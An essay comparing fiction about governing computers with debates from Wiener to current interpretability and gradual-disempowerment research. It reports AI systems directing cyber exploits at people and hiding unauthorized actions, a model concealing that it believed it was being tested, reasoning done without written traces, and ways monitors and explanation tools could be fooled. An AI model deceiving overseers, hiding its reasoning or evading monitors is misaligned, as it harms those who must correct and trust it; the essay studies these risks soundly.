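*The Tale of the Big Computer* (Alfvén, 1966) is told after the handover to computers is complete. Hannes Alfvén, a Swedish physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, published the book under the name Olof Johannesson. Its narrator is a historian, apparently a computer, who regards the evolution of life as a long detour on the way to data-processing machines. The narrator considers humans great because only they were intelligent enough to see that computers were the purpose of evolution.

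The historian justifies the rule of computers with a "Sociological Complexity Theorem", which holds that organizing a society is too hard for any number of human brains. A three-day weather forecast is useless if people need more than three days to calculate it. The historian argues that organizing a society has the same problem on a larger scale. While people study conditions, choose measures and carry them out, new inventions change the conditions, so the measures are out of date before they take effect and may do more harm than good. Adding more brains doesn't help, because speech and writing are too slow to coordinate them.

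There is some truth in this. Air Force planners in the 1940s couldn't redo their calculations when a plan changed late. But the historian only sketches the theorem without proving it. Computers shorten the time it takes to study a society, but a new railroad still takes years to build. Computers also speed up invention, so conditions change faster. If the study shrinks from five years to one day, but building still takes five years and conditions now change every two, the plan will be out of date before the railroad is finished. The historian also assumes that someone must understand the whole society to run it. Markets work without this, though they have failures of their own.

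By the narrator's standards, the computers cannot have failed. The narrator counts a development as progress if it led to more or better computers, so even the formation of minerals in the young Earth qualifies. The history includes one appalling disaster, in which society stops functioning. Afterward computers take over the maintenance of other computers, and the narrator counts the whole period as an age of fantastic advances. The story includes no account from a human survivor, who might have judged the period differently.

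Alfvén agrees with Asimov and Vonnegut about how authority passes to machines. People follow the computers' advice because it is good, and the historian remarks that one might "even venture to say commands". In *Colossus*, by contrast, people give up authority only after losing a battle.

### How common these fears were

A handful of frightening stories can't show what most writers thought, and scholars who have read more widely disagree. Ascher discussed about thirty works in 1962, four years before *Colossus* came out. She found some in which machines dominate or destroy people, but judged that more of the stories reminded readers that people remain responsible for what computers do. She quotes a newspaper editorial that reassured anyone worried about machines taking over that "one can always pull out the plug".

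She was less reassuring about real computers. She thought the human decision was often just "a last obvious step" after someone had written the program and chosen which facts mattered, even though people might say that the computer only gathered information and a human being decided. Swift was in this position before he turned to tossing a coin.

Franklin, writing in 2000, thinks fiction about automation tended to be pessimistic and that stories about people depending too much on machines were already common by the 1930s. He places "With Folded Hands" in this tradition and says stories of computers causing catastrophes flourished in the 1960s. Neither he nor Ascher counts the stories, but they disagree less than they seem to, because Ascher wrote before most of the catastrophe stories appeared and largely left out robots, including Williamson's humanoids.

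Patricia Warrick made the most systematic attempt to classify these stories in *The Cybernetic Imagination in Science Fiction* (1980). According to the publisher's abstract, reproduced in xirdalium's *cybernetic science fiction*, she examined more than 200 stories and novels written between 1930 and 1977 and sorted their imagined worlds into isolated, closed and open systems. Isolated systems are small settings with a few characters and one problem. Closed systems are societies that have stopped changing, and modern science fiction mostly portrays them as grim. In open systems, people and machines keep developing, often peacefully. Warrick preferred open systems and complained that many writers relied on stock conventions instead of understanding the science.

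Her categories describe the world of a story rather than its author's fear, so they don't translate directly into a percentage of fearful stories. Such a percentage would also be a poor guide to what writers expected, because a computer that passes its weekly checks gives a novelist very little to write about.

Some writers built plots around friendly machines. In 1966, the year of *Colossus*, Robert Heinlein published *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, in which the central computer of a lunar colony helps the colonists win their freedom from Earth. It does this partly by posing as a human leader named Adam Selene, and most of his followers never learn that he is a computer.

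## Can people check a machine that outpaces them?

While novelists were imagining computers that govern, scholars were discussing them too. In December 1948, a year and a half before Asimov published "The Evitable Conflict", the Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle raised the idea in the French newspaper *Le Monde*. He was reviewing *Cybernetics*, in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener treated control and communication in animals and machines as a single subject. Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that would collect information about a whole society and estimate the likely results of political decisions.

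Dubarle thought of politics as a game. A state with such a machine would know more than any other player, so it could offer the rest a choice between joining its plan and immediate ruin, without violence. He did not expect this soon, because people change the rules while they play, which upsets any forecast. Forecasts could become reliable if most people were too ignorant to see how the state was using them, or willing to leave their decisions to it. Asimov's Machines seem to benefit from both. Officials follow them willingly, and Susan Calvin thinks they are moving their opponents out of power without anyone noticing.

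In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener replied that Dubarle's machine was far too crude to take control of anyone by itself. He was more afraid that a few people would use it to control the rest, or that politicians would treat people as mechanically as if a machine had written their policies. Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist who became one of his critics, thought Wiener was still fairly calm in 1952. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) quotes a paper from that time in which Wiener traced the danger of machines to "our own stupidities and shortcomings".

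### Wiener's argument from speed

By 1960 Wiener was more worried, apparently because computers had begun to learn. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) concedes that people can perhaps eventually understand any machine they build. But a machine may finish its task long before they understand what it is doing, and then their criticism comes too late to matter, even if the machine is no cleverer than they are. He compares this to a driver who sees a wall. At 60 miles an hour, a driver who needs a second and a half to react travels 132 feet before touching the brake.

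An off switch doesn't solve this problem, because the operator may not know when to use it. She could then be like the patients with locomotor ataxia whom Wiener describes, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because they can't feel the position of their limbs.

Under Wiener's condition for a successful correction, people must see the results, understand them and act before the harm becomes permanent. A computer that acts in milliseconds leaves them very little time. But a delay in seeing the results can cause just as much trouble, as Wiener's example of a bottle factory shows. The owner programs the factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. This can happen even if the factory is neither fast nor intelligent, because the owner finds out too late that the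 bottles aren't selling.

Wiener's argument is easy to answer in the case of the bottles, because the owner could have set the factory to stop whenever the warehouse held a month's sales, without understanding anything else about the program. Many fast machines are harmless for a similar reason. A payroll program works faster than any clerk can follow, but someone can check the payments before the money goes out. Wiener's argument applies best where nobody can delay the action to check it, as with a decision to launch missiles, or where nobody has thought of the right limit.

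His main evidence came from checkers. A simple program scored each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move, each multiplied by a weight. A learning program also periodically analyzed its past games and changed the weights to match the games it had won. For example, a program might give 5 points for a captured piece and 1 point for each square it can move to. A capture that leaves it three fewer squares to move to scores 5 − 3 = 2, so the program takes the piece. If it later raises the second weight to 2, the same capture scores 5 − 6 = −1, and the program doesn't take the piece. Its programmer can read the new weight in a second, but would have to go back through the games to find out why it works better.

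According to Wiener, checkers programs could beat the people who wrote them after 10 to 20 hours of play, and so escaped "the completely effective control of the man who has made them". He also noticed that they were clumsy at finishing off an opponent because they used the same weights throughout the game. Anyone could see this weakness because a game of checkers produces a winner within an hour.

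Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would decide when to launch nuclear weapons. He pointed out that nobody could train them on real nuclear wars, because humanity would probably not survive enough of them. Their makers would have to use war games scored by points. If the scoring did not match what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points in a way the country would not survive. If people can't interfere with a fast machine once it starts, he wrote, they had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really desire, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

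### What Samuel's refutation answers

Samuel worked at IBM, and Wiener credits him in *God and Golem, Inc* with writing its checkers program. Samuel published a refutation in *Science* in September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces its central passage. He argues that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from an occasional malfunction. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He wrote that anyone who believes otherwise must either believe in magic or think that human will is an illusion.

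Arthur Samuel's argument is a good answer to anyone who fears that a computer will start wanting things. Wiener had partly invited it by taking seriously Samuel Butler's old prediction that machines would come to dominate people, and by comparing an intelligent machine to a clever slave who ends up directing his master. Arthur Samuel was also right that losing to a program at checkers is a very limited loss of control. The program only moves pieces, and he could stop it whenever he liked.

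Wiener's argument holds even if the machine has no will. The bottle factory does what its owner asked, and so would a machine that won a war game on points. Samuel's own account shows how the trouble arises, since the "subsidiary intentions" that follow from a programmer's instructions include ones the programmer never thought of. In one sense, the rules of checkers already contain every possible game, but knowing the rules doesn't tell anyone how to win. Wiener asks in *God and Golem* whether a creator can play a significant game with his own creature. Samuel lost to his own checkers program, which could hardly have happened if he had been able to foresee everything that followed from his instructions.

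Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and he still held that view in 1981, when he wrote that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified. The record up to then supported him, but people had put machines in charge of very little, and Samuel himself noted that the fully automatic factory still didn't exist. He added that nobody in 1952 could have foreseen how fast and complex computers would become, which is also a reason not to rely too much on the record up to 1981.

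Present AI systems fit Samuel's description less well. Instead of writing the rules that a large language model follows, programmers set up a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model does well on the training tasks. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's model Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. As a defender of Samuel could argue, this behavior may well come from something in the training. But people can't read what they have specified through training, which makes Samuel's assurance that they specify a machine's intentions in advance less comforting.

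### Looking inside a model

Anthropic can look at every number in its own models, which is better access than Stephen Byerley ever gets to Asimov's Machines, but it can't understand most of what it finds. Lindsey, whose team works on this problem, writes that for years the team's main aim was to explain fully how a model works by breaking it into understandable parts and describing how they combine. This has proven difficult, and over the past year the team has moved toward work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

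Google DeepMind's researchers had already made a similar change. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes their move from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems where they can measure their progress. Two of the best-equipped groups in the field have therefore stopped treating full inspection as their main goal. This doesn't show that full inspection is impossible, and Asimov's Vincent Silver would have welcomed the partial methods they now use.

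Lindsey reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving feasible. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one method. While a model reads or writes, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers make two copies of the model and train the first to describe an activation in a short English text, and the second to reconstruct the activation from that text. If the reconstruction is close to the original, the description must have contained much of the information in it. For example, a description might mention that the user is probably a nurse, although she never said so.

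The training rewards the copies only for recovering the numbers, whether or not the description is true. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code in which "rainy weather" stood for an intention to deceive. They would recover the numbers perfectly, but a human reader would learn nothing about the deception. Both copies start out as ordinary language models, which probably makes them more likely to use words in their usual senses but does not guarantee it. The researchers therefore checked their findings with other methods. They also tested the tool on a model deliberately trained to misbehave. AI agents that used the tool were better at finding what was wrong with the model than agents without it.

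Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool turned up cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Questioning might have missed these cases. A similar tool would have strengthened the test Calvin could have given the Machines. A Machine might recognize the test and behave well on purpose, so a good result would have meant more if she could have seen whether it did recognize the test.

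Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey's team does not think they are reliable enough to be the main defense. Such a monitor can work as fast as the model it checks, which partly answers Wiener's objection, but people still have to review its alarms. If a system performs 10 million actions, 100 of them harmful, a monitor that catches 90 of the harmful actions and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the harmless ones will raise about 10,090 alarms. People would need about 840 hours to review these at five minutes each, and would still miss ten harmful actions.

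Many current models write out their reasoning as they work on a problem, and people or other programs can read it. This is more useful than asking a machine for its reasons afterward, because the text is less likely to be a made-up excuse. But Lindsey reports that a recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

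### Proofs that nobody has to understand

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. A person looking for the factors of 8,051 might try dividing it by each prime number in turn and succeed on the 23rd attempt, with 83. Checking that 83 times 97 is 8,051 takes only one multiplication, whether the factors came from a person, a computer or a lucky guess.

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published an answer to the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. The problem concerns operators on a Hilbert space, which can be pictured as a space whose points are endless lists of numbers. An operator is a rule that moves every point in an orderly way without stretching distances beyond a fixed factor. For example, one operator shifts each list along by one place and puts a zero in front, so that (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) becomes (0, x₁, x₂, …). The lists that begin with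 zero form a smaller space, and the operator never moves a point out of it. The problem asks whether every operator has such a space, apart from the two trivial cases of the zero point and the whole space. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator without one. The paper is five pages long, according to *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026).

Anthropic's researchers read the argument, and the company also released it in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, so nobody has to rely on their judgment. Every step of a Lean proof must follow by fixed rules from earlier steps or from axioms, and a fairly small program called a kernel checks that it does. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent check. The auditors rebuilt the proof on their own machine, and three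 kernels written in different programming languages accepted it. To test whether one of the kernels would reject a faulty proof, they also gave it a version missing a necessary axiom, which it rejected.

Each of these kernels checks the proof independently, whereas Asimov's four Machines take one another's results as data, which makes their agreement poor evidence. A mathematician who trusts the kernels doesn't need to trust Claude. The kernels are also ordinary programs that people can read, and they don't learn.

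A kernel does not check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. Mathematicians found operators without such subspaces in the 1980s, but in Banach spaces, a broader class that includes Hilbert spaces. If someone had mistakenly written the Lean statement about the broader class, the kernels would have accepted a proof of something already known. The auditors therefore compared the statement with the original problem, definition by definition. The risk of a wrong statement is a mild form of the "colorful imitation" Wiener warned about. It is mild because the statement is short enough for a person to check thoroughly, whereas the Lean files for the proof run to 3,753 lines.

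People can confirm that a proof is correct without understanding it, as happened with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with Claude and released it only as millions of lines of Lean code. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that two organizations responsible for Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day. A written version would take about 60,000 pages, and a mathematician reading 20 pages a day would need more than eight years to finish it.

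Wiener expected people to understand a machine's work only long after it had finished. He was right in this case, but he had not considered that they might still be able to check the result within a day. Many mathematicians are unhappy about this, because they want a proof to teach them something. In the inequality r + u + a < h, a proof checker removes the need for u, and r is close to zero because the proof is itself the result.

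### Why an economic plan has no such checker

People can check part of an economic plan in the same way. For example, a factory might have 100 units of steel and 150 days of labor. A stove takes one unit of steel and one day, and a refrigerator takes one unit and two days. The planners value a stove at 2 points and a refrigerator at 3. A computer recommends making 50 of each, worth 250 points in all. To prove that no plan is better, it assigns a value of 1 point to each unit of steel and each day of labor. A stove then uses resources worth 2 points and a refrigerator uses resources worth 3, so neither product is worth more than what goes into it. All the steel and labor together are worth 250 points, so no plan can be worth more than that.

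An auditor could follow this proof without knowing how the computer found the plan, and similar proofs exist for linear programs with thousands of products. If the Machines had planned this way, Byerley could have asked for such a proof. But the proof depends on the values the planners assign to each product. If they valued a refrigerator at 5 points instead of 3, the best plan would be 75 refrigerators and no stoves, and the computer could prove this equally well. People who need a stove would have good reason to object, and no calculation can settle how much their objection should count. A country has no agreed statement of its economy's purpose that planners could look up, as a mathematician can look up the statement of the invariant subspace problem.

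Even if everyone agreed on the aim, it would take decades to judge the results. Suppose a new planning machine raises annual economic growth from 2 percent to 2.5 percent, and growth normally varies by about 2 percentage points from year to year for unrelated reasons. Averaging over n years reduces that variation to about 2/√n points, so the half-point improvement would be twice as large as the remaining variation only after 64 years. By then the economy, the machine and most of the people who approved it would have changed. Wiener made the same complaint about war, whose techniques would change before anyone had enough experience to program a machine for it.

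If the machine caused a famine, people would notice quickly, even without statistics. But a gradual loss, like the one Byerley finds in his waste figures, could go unnoticed for decades because it would fall within normal variation.

The figure of 64 years also depends on knowing what growth would have been without the machine, which nobody knows because an economy follows only one plan at a time. For smaller questions, governments try a policy in some towns and not in others, which works if the towns have little effect on each other. It would work poorly for Asimov's regions, because there are only four and they depend on one another's output. Planners could instead compare plans in a computer model of the economy, but this would have the same weakness as Wiener's war game, in which a machine learns to win by rules somebody wrote and people find out later whether the rules were realistic.

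Central planning is an extreme case, but much ordinary work raises some of the same difficulties. If an AI system writes a program to sort a list, anyone can run it and check whether the list is in order. But if it advises a school on how to teach reading, the school will wait years for results, and parents may disagree about what counts as success.

### Machines that help build machines

AI research contains both kinds of work, and AI systems now do a substantial part of it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's research and development Claude leads under human supervision. The estimated share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Campbell (2026) reported the August figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

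This is still a long way from Asimov's ten-step construction, in which people designed only the first brain alone. At Anthropic, people still led most of the work in August and could reject what Claude did. But modern researchers already lack much of the understanding that U. S. Robots lost over ten steps. Asimov's engineers understood their first brain, while modern researchers could not fully explain a large model even when people did all the work of building it, because the training process, not a designer, sets the numbers inside.

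Engineers can time a training program to check whether Claude has made it faster. It is harder for them to check Claude's changes to how the next model learns to behave, because a model may behave well in tests and differently elsewhere. A growing share of AI-led work is therefore more worrying in research on behavior than in research on speed, and a single percentage doesn't distinguish between the two.

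Outsiders would also find the 26 percent figure hard to check, because Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind it. Byerley was in a similar position when he had to ask the manufacturer whether the Machines were sound. Anthropic says it plans to give independent evaluators from several organizations about the same access to its systems as its own risk assessors. They could start by having people rate a random sample of the same projects without seeing the models' ratings.

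## What the stories share with gradual disempowerment, and what they lack

At best, independent evaluators can confirm that an AI system does what its owner wants. People could lose influence over their societies even if every system passed that test. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen, and contrasts it with the abrupt takeovers that AI safety researchers more often discuss. Its argument doesn't require any machine to rebel, deceive anyone or want power.

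### The six claims

Their argument consists of six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures now broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People influence these systems in two ways. They act deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems also need their labor and thought in order to run. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.
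3. If AI replaces that labor and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company that grows rich by using AI can lobby for looser rules, which make it richer still.
6. If all the systems drift together, people may end up unable to command resources or affect what happens. In the worst case they could not even feed themselves.

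The first claim is modest, since it is qualified by "broadly" and many governments already neglect their citizens. The fourth would be true of any powerful tool. The second and third are the most distinctive, because they imply that people owe much of their political power to being useful.

### Why votes, strikes and spending weaken together

Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on wages and on what wage earners buy. A strike by half the workforce would cut its revenue at a rate of about $40 billion a year, so it has to negotiate. Later, AI does most of the work, and the government raises $200 billion a year, $190 billion from companies that run AI and $10 billion from wage earners. The same strike would now cost it $5 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of its revenue. The government can afford to treat people better than before, but it has much less reason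 to.

People who lose their wages have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what they want. They can still vote, but a government that canceled an election used to risk strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who refused to fire on their neighbors. If AI takes over policing and fighting as well, that risk shrinks. Votes, strikes and spending weaken together because all three depended partly on the need for people to work and fight.

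*Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, compares this to states that live on oil revenue and so have little incentive to look after their people. It gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where many citizens live comfortably but have little say in government. This probably makes the two countries better examples, since they show that a state can share its wealth without sharing power. Norway, a stable democracy before it found oil, shares both. This suggests that the order of events matters, and it supports the paper's advice to pass the tax while governments still depend on workers.

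The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes special corporations for AI agents. It responds to the objection that these would speed up disempowerment partly by arguing that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. People will have those powers in law, and could do a great deal with them in the early stages. But Kulveit and colleagues doubt that legal powers are enough once a government no longer needs the people who hold them. In Vonnegut's novel, Americans can still vote, but the president they elect has nothing to decide.

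### Why anyone would let it happen

Kulveit and colleagues put much of the blame on competition. An accounting firm might spend $95 on staff to do a job for which it charges $100, while a rival does the job with AI for $60 and charges $80. If the first firm matches that price and keeps its staff, it loses $15 on every job. Its owner may value the staff and dislike AI, but she will have to adopt it or close. Governments face similar pressure from rival states. Once people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they also have less reason to train for it, which makes the expectation more likely to come true.

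The obvious reply to fears of automation is that machines have been replacing workers for two centuries and people have found other work. The Wilson Quarterly's *Technology's Revenge* recalls that most economists had always regarded these fears as nonsense, and that the boom after *Player Piano* seemed to prove the economists right.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, uses farming to explain why past automation left people with work and why he doubts that AI will do the same. When machines do 90 percent of a job, a worker can do ten times as much of the remaining 10 percent, so she produces ten times as much and her pay can rise. When machines do all of it, farm employment collapses, but people can move to factories and later to offices. Amodei thinks AI may close off this route because it matches human thinking in general, so it will also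 be good at the new jobs, and because it improves quickly wherever it falls short. If he is wrong, the third claim is much weaker, because firms and governments would still need people for something.

People might remain prosperous for a long time. If the economy grew a hundredfold while people's share of its output fell from all of it to 5 percent, they would be five times as rich. But whoever controlled the other 95 percent could outbid them for anything scarce, such as land or energy, and outspend them in politics. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this relative loss of power from an absolute one, in which people can no longer meet their basic needs. The first might lead to the second, but it doesn't have to.

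A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Gradual Disempowerment* thought a less drastic outcome was likely, in which AI-run companies make their human owners rich, since shareholders today often have little idea what their companies are doing and collect the profits anyway. Most people would still have no influence, because they own few shares or none. That outcome also depends on the owners' property rights lasting. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that they might, since keeping people alive would be very cheap, but that it would be frightening to be the "useless head of state" of a machine economy nobody understands. The description nearly fits President Lynn, who dedicates EPICAC XIV without understanding it.

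Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's (2025) forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, questioned whether a peaceful loss of power would be bad. His example was the aristocracy, which lost influence because of the industrial revolution, a change few people now regret. Susan Calvin takes much the same attitude when she says it might be wonderful for the Machines to be in charge. But the aristocrats lost power to other human beings, under governments that still needed workers, soldiers and taxpayers, roles a former duke could fill. Barnett's comparison should therefore reassure someone who cares equally about whoever ends up in control, but not someone who wants human beings to keep a say.

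### Five points of comparison

The three main works differ from this argument and from one another in what starts the change and how far it has gone by the end.

| | Gradual disempowerment | "The Evitable Conflict" | *Player Piano* | *Colossus* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What drives adoption | Competition among firms and states | Fear of war, then good results | A wartime labor shortage, then efficiency | The nuclear arms race |
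| What is in charge | Many AI systems and institutions | Four linked Machines | A planning computer, many simple machines, and hiring rules | Two computers that merge |
| Machine aims | Not required | Uncertain | None | Yes |
| Prosperity | Possible for a long time | Yes | Plenty of goods, but low pay for most | Promised in return for obedience |
| Way back | Narrows with time | Probably open in some regions | Still open at the end | Closed almost at once |

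*Player Piano* comes closest to the central mechanism of gradual disempowerment. Rudy Hertz and his neighbors in Homestead have lost their influence because the Ilium Works would run just as well without them. They have kept all their legal rights, and the shops are full of refrigerators and televisions. Vonnegut also sees that the engineers will be replaced next, and has Bud Calhoun lose his job to a device he designed.

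But Vonnegut never really explains why the government goes on supporting people it doesn't need. Some officials may feel an obligation, and others may fear more riots. Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that neither motive is secure, because a new generation of officials may feel less obligation and better surveillance would make riots less frightening. The novel describes an early and fairly mild stage of the process, in which human managers still hold the good jobs and the government still pays the road menders.

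"The Evitable Conflict" handles prosperity better than *Player Piano* does. Most of Asimov's characters have stopped checking the Machines because life is good, and Byerley has trouble interesting anyone in the errors he is investigating because they cause little suffering. In *Player Piano*, Paul can see the misery by driving across the river. If people in a real society were losing influence while growing five times richer, their complaints would probably sound more like Byerley's than like those of the men in the Homestead saloon.

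How well Asimov's story fits in other respects depends on whether Calvin's theory is correct. If the Machines are secretly demoting their opponents, then a few machines with a common aim have taken over the world, and the story is a gentler version of *Colossus*. If the errors have ordinary causes, the Machines have no aim of their own, and people have come to depend on a system they can't judge. That version is much closer to gradual disempowerment, but readers can't tell from the story which version is true. People in a real case might have the same difficulty. An official who found that AI systems kept routing work around human managers would want to know whether this was planned, but the managers would be losing influence either way.

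*Colossus*, by contrast, depicts a sudden loss of control rather than a gradual one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) distinguishes the two. In the sudden kind, a single capable AI takes direct steps that lead to catastrophe. In the gradual kind, many agents affect one another, nobody intends the outcome, and small changes can have large and unexpected effects. Colossus and Guardian begin as two agents, and their makers do not intend them to combine, but once they merge, the plot follows the sudden pattern, with one machine, one plan and an obvious enemy.

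Chin's historical example of gradual loss is the stock market crash of May 6, 2010. One large sell order set off selling by fast trading programs, and American shares lost almost $1 trillion in value and recovered, all within half an hour. Traders had spent years handing their decisions to these programs. Nobody lost their freedom, as Chin acknowledges, but the crash does suggest that sudden and gradual loss are harder to separate than the table implies, because a slow handover can end in a fast failure. The film *Colossus* starts on the morning of the handover and shows none of the slow process by which the United States came to think it reasonable.

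### Whether the loss is permanent

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a paper set in an imagined 2049, sketches how a handover might become permanent. Institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they cut it. Without practice, people lose the ability to deliberate well, and then they can't challenge the systems that replaced them. The paper has no data to show how strong each of these causal links is.

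In *Player Piano* the chain is only partly complete. Enough machinists are alive to teach their trade, and the rebels in Ilium briefly have a city with few working machines, but they start repairing everything because they enjoy it. Neither Kulveit's economic mechanism nor the loss of skill explains this, and it may be the novel's most original idea. A society could keep both the skill and the opportunity to go back, and still not do so because nobody dislikes any single step forward.

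In Asimov's story, Ngoma's confidence that the Tropics could manage without their Machine will become less justified each year that he does not test it. Ching's region probably can no longer give up its Machine, since a failed yeast plan would mean famine. The four regions may show better than anything else in these stories how a loss of control could become permanent in one place while remaining reversible in another.

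In *Colossus*, people lose their chance to stop the computer when it is sealed off, but they still know that they would have to disarm the missiles. The problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe is harder in this respect. If a society lost its influence gradually, no single machine or law would be responsible, so there would be no equivalent of the missiles to disarm.

### Where competition and culture come in

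*Colossus* contains the most competition of the three stories, and it is also the fastest. Each superpower builds a defense computer partly because it fears what the other is building. Very little competition remains in the two slower stories. If competition drives gradual disempowerment, *Colossus* should be the most gradual of the three.

In *Player Piano*, automation begins with war. Glenn (2016), in *Golden Age Sci-Fi 75 (25)*, a short guide to the novel, writes that engineers automated manual labor out of necessity while the male workforce was overseas. The war is direct competition between states. Afterward, however, national councils coordinate industry, so the Ilium Works could keep its machinists without being bankrupted by another refrigerator maker.

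Vonnegut's problem should therefore be easier to solve than Kulveit's. Kroner and Gelhorne could decide to spare seventy-two jobs at the petroleum terminals, and the country would only pay a little more for fuel. The Ghost Shirt Society's proposal to consider the effects of each machine before introducing it would be practical there. The owner of the accounting firm, however, would need every rival to accept the same rule, and her government would need other governments to accept it, or the work might move abroad.

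Asimov's world has even less competition, because a single government oversees all four regions. Rama Vrasayana loses his iodine plant to a more efficient one, but the Machine is supposed to direct both. "With Folded Hands" gives a better account of market pressure, since each person who accepts the humanoids' offer makes it harder for Underhill to refuse.

Culture plays a smaller part in all three stories than in gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to produce much of what people read and watch, and to keep many of them company, so ideas could spread because they suit machines or their owners. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, especially praises its point that, until now, a culture that stopped people from being productive tended not to last, because its members had to eat. Villagers who came to believe farming was wicked would have to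 give up the belief or starve. If machines grow the food, people can hold beliefs that are bad for them without going hungry.

Vonnegut imagines nearly the opposite. The people of Homestead are miserable because their work is gone and they still believe that a man should be useful. A Freethink essay connects the old railroad conductor's complaint, that the machine that replaced him can't do enough, with a remark by the journalist Ezra Klein. Klein observed that Americans aren't used to debating how or whether to adopt a technology because they are used to it simply being adopted. This habit helps explain why the crowd repairs the Orange-O machine. It is a cultural cause, but it comes from people, and no machine in the novel has written a book or befriended anyone. The book clubs do narrow the culture by using surveys to decide what gets printed, but people still write the books.

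### Jedlička's objection

In August 2026, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences published *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique of gradual scenarios. One of its two main examples is the work of Kulveit and colleagues. The other is a 2025 paper by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who distinguishes decisive risks, in which AI causes a catastrophe abruptly, from accumulative ones.

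In Kasirzadeh's accumulative account, as Jedlička summarizes it, AI does many kinds of moderate damage at once. It manipulates people, makes computer and biological attacks easier, extends surveillance, erodes trust, destabilizes the economy and violates rights. Each harm makes society less able to withstand the next. A country could normally survive a bank panic, for example, but might not if a tenth of its workers had just lost their jobs, hackers had shut down the payment system, and nobody believed the government's announcements.

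Kasirzadeh's account ends in collapse, while in Kulveit's, society can keep running smoothly for the benefit of something other than people. None of the three main stories follows her pattern closely. Asimov's Machines have, if anything, made the world more stable, and the takeover in *Colossus* is what she calls decisive.

Jedlička objects that both accounts treat people as onlookers. They include feedback that makes matters worse, but not feedback that slows the process. People who lose their jobs to AI, for instance, may vote to limit it, and fewer jobs will then disappear. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers attacked threshing machines. He also expects different countries to take different paths. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and the Chinese government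 tightly controls its economy, so neither would necessarily follow the United States.

He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door, which people can choose whether to pass through. Much of the disagreement is about how free that choice is. The accountant sees the door and would rather not go through it, but her rival already has. Jedlička could answer that governments have often restricted how firms compete, for example by banning child labor. But they did so when they needed adult workers and wanted their votes.

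His criticism is stronger if the paper is read as a forecast than if it is read as a warning. Kulveit and colleagues recommend ways of resisting the process, such as limits on what AI may do and new taxes on what it earns, which would make little sense if they thought resistance was impossible. They also give reasons to expect resistance to fail. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and AI may strengthen the security forces that a revolt would face. Jedlička mentions the second reason but thinks they develop the possibility of conflict too little. Kulveit and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply by early December 2026.

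The stories are an intermediate case, because opposition exists in all of them but always fails. The first pages of Vonnegut's novel mention riots that the authorities put down after the war, and thousands of people they jailed under laws against sabotage. Paul's society is quiet partly because his side won that conflict. Jedlička allows for this when he writes that a suppressed revolt may strengthen the existing order for decades. He also thinks a long gradual phase might end in a sudden eruption, much as happens in the novel's last chapters.

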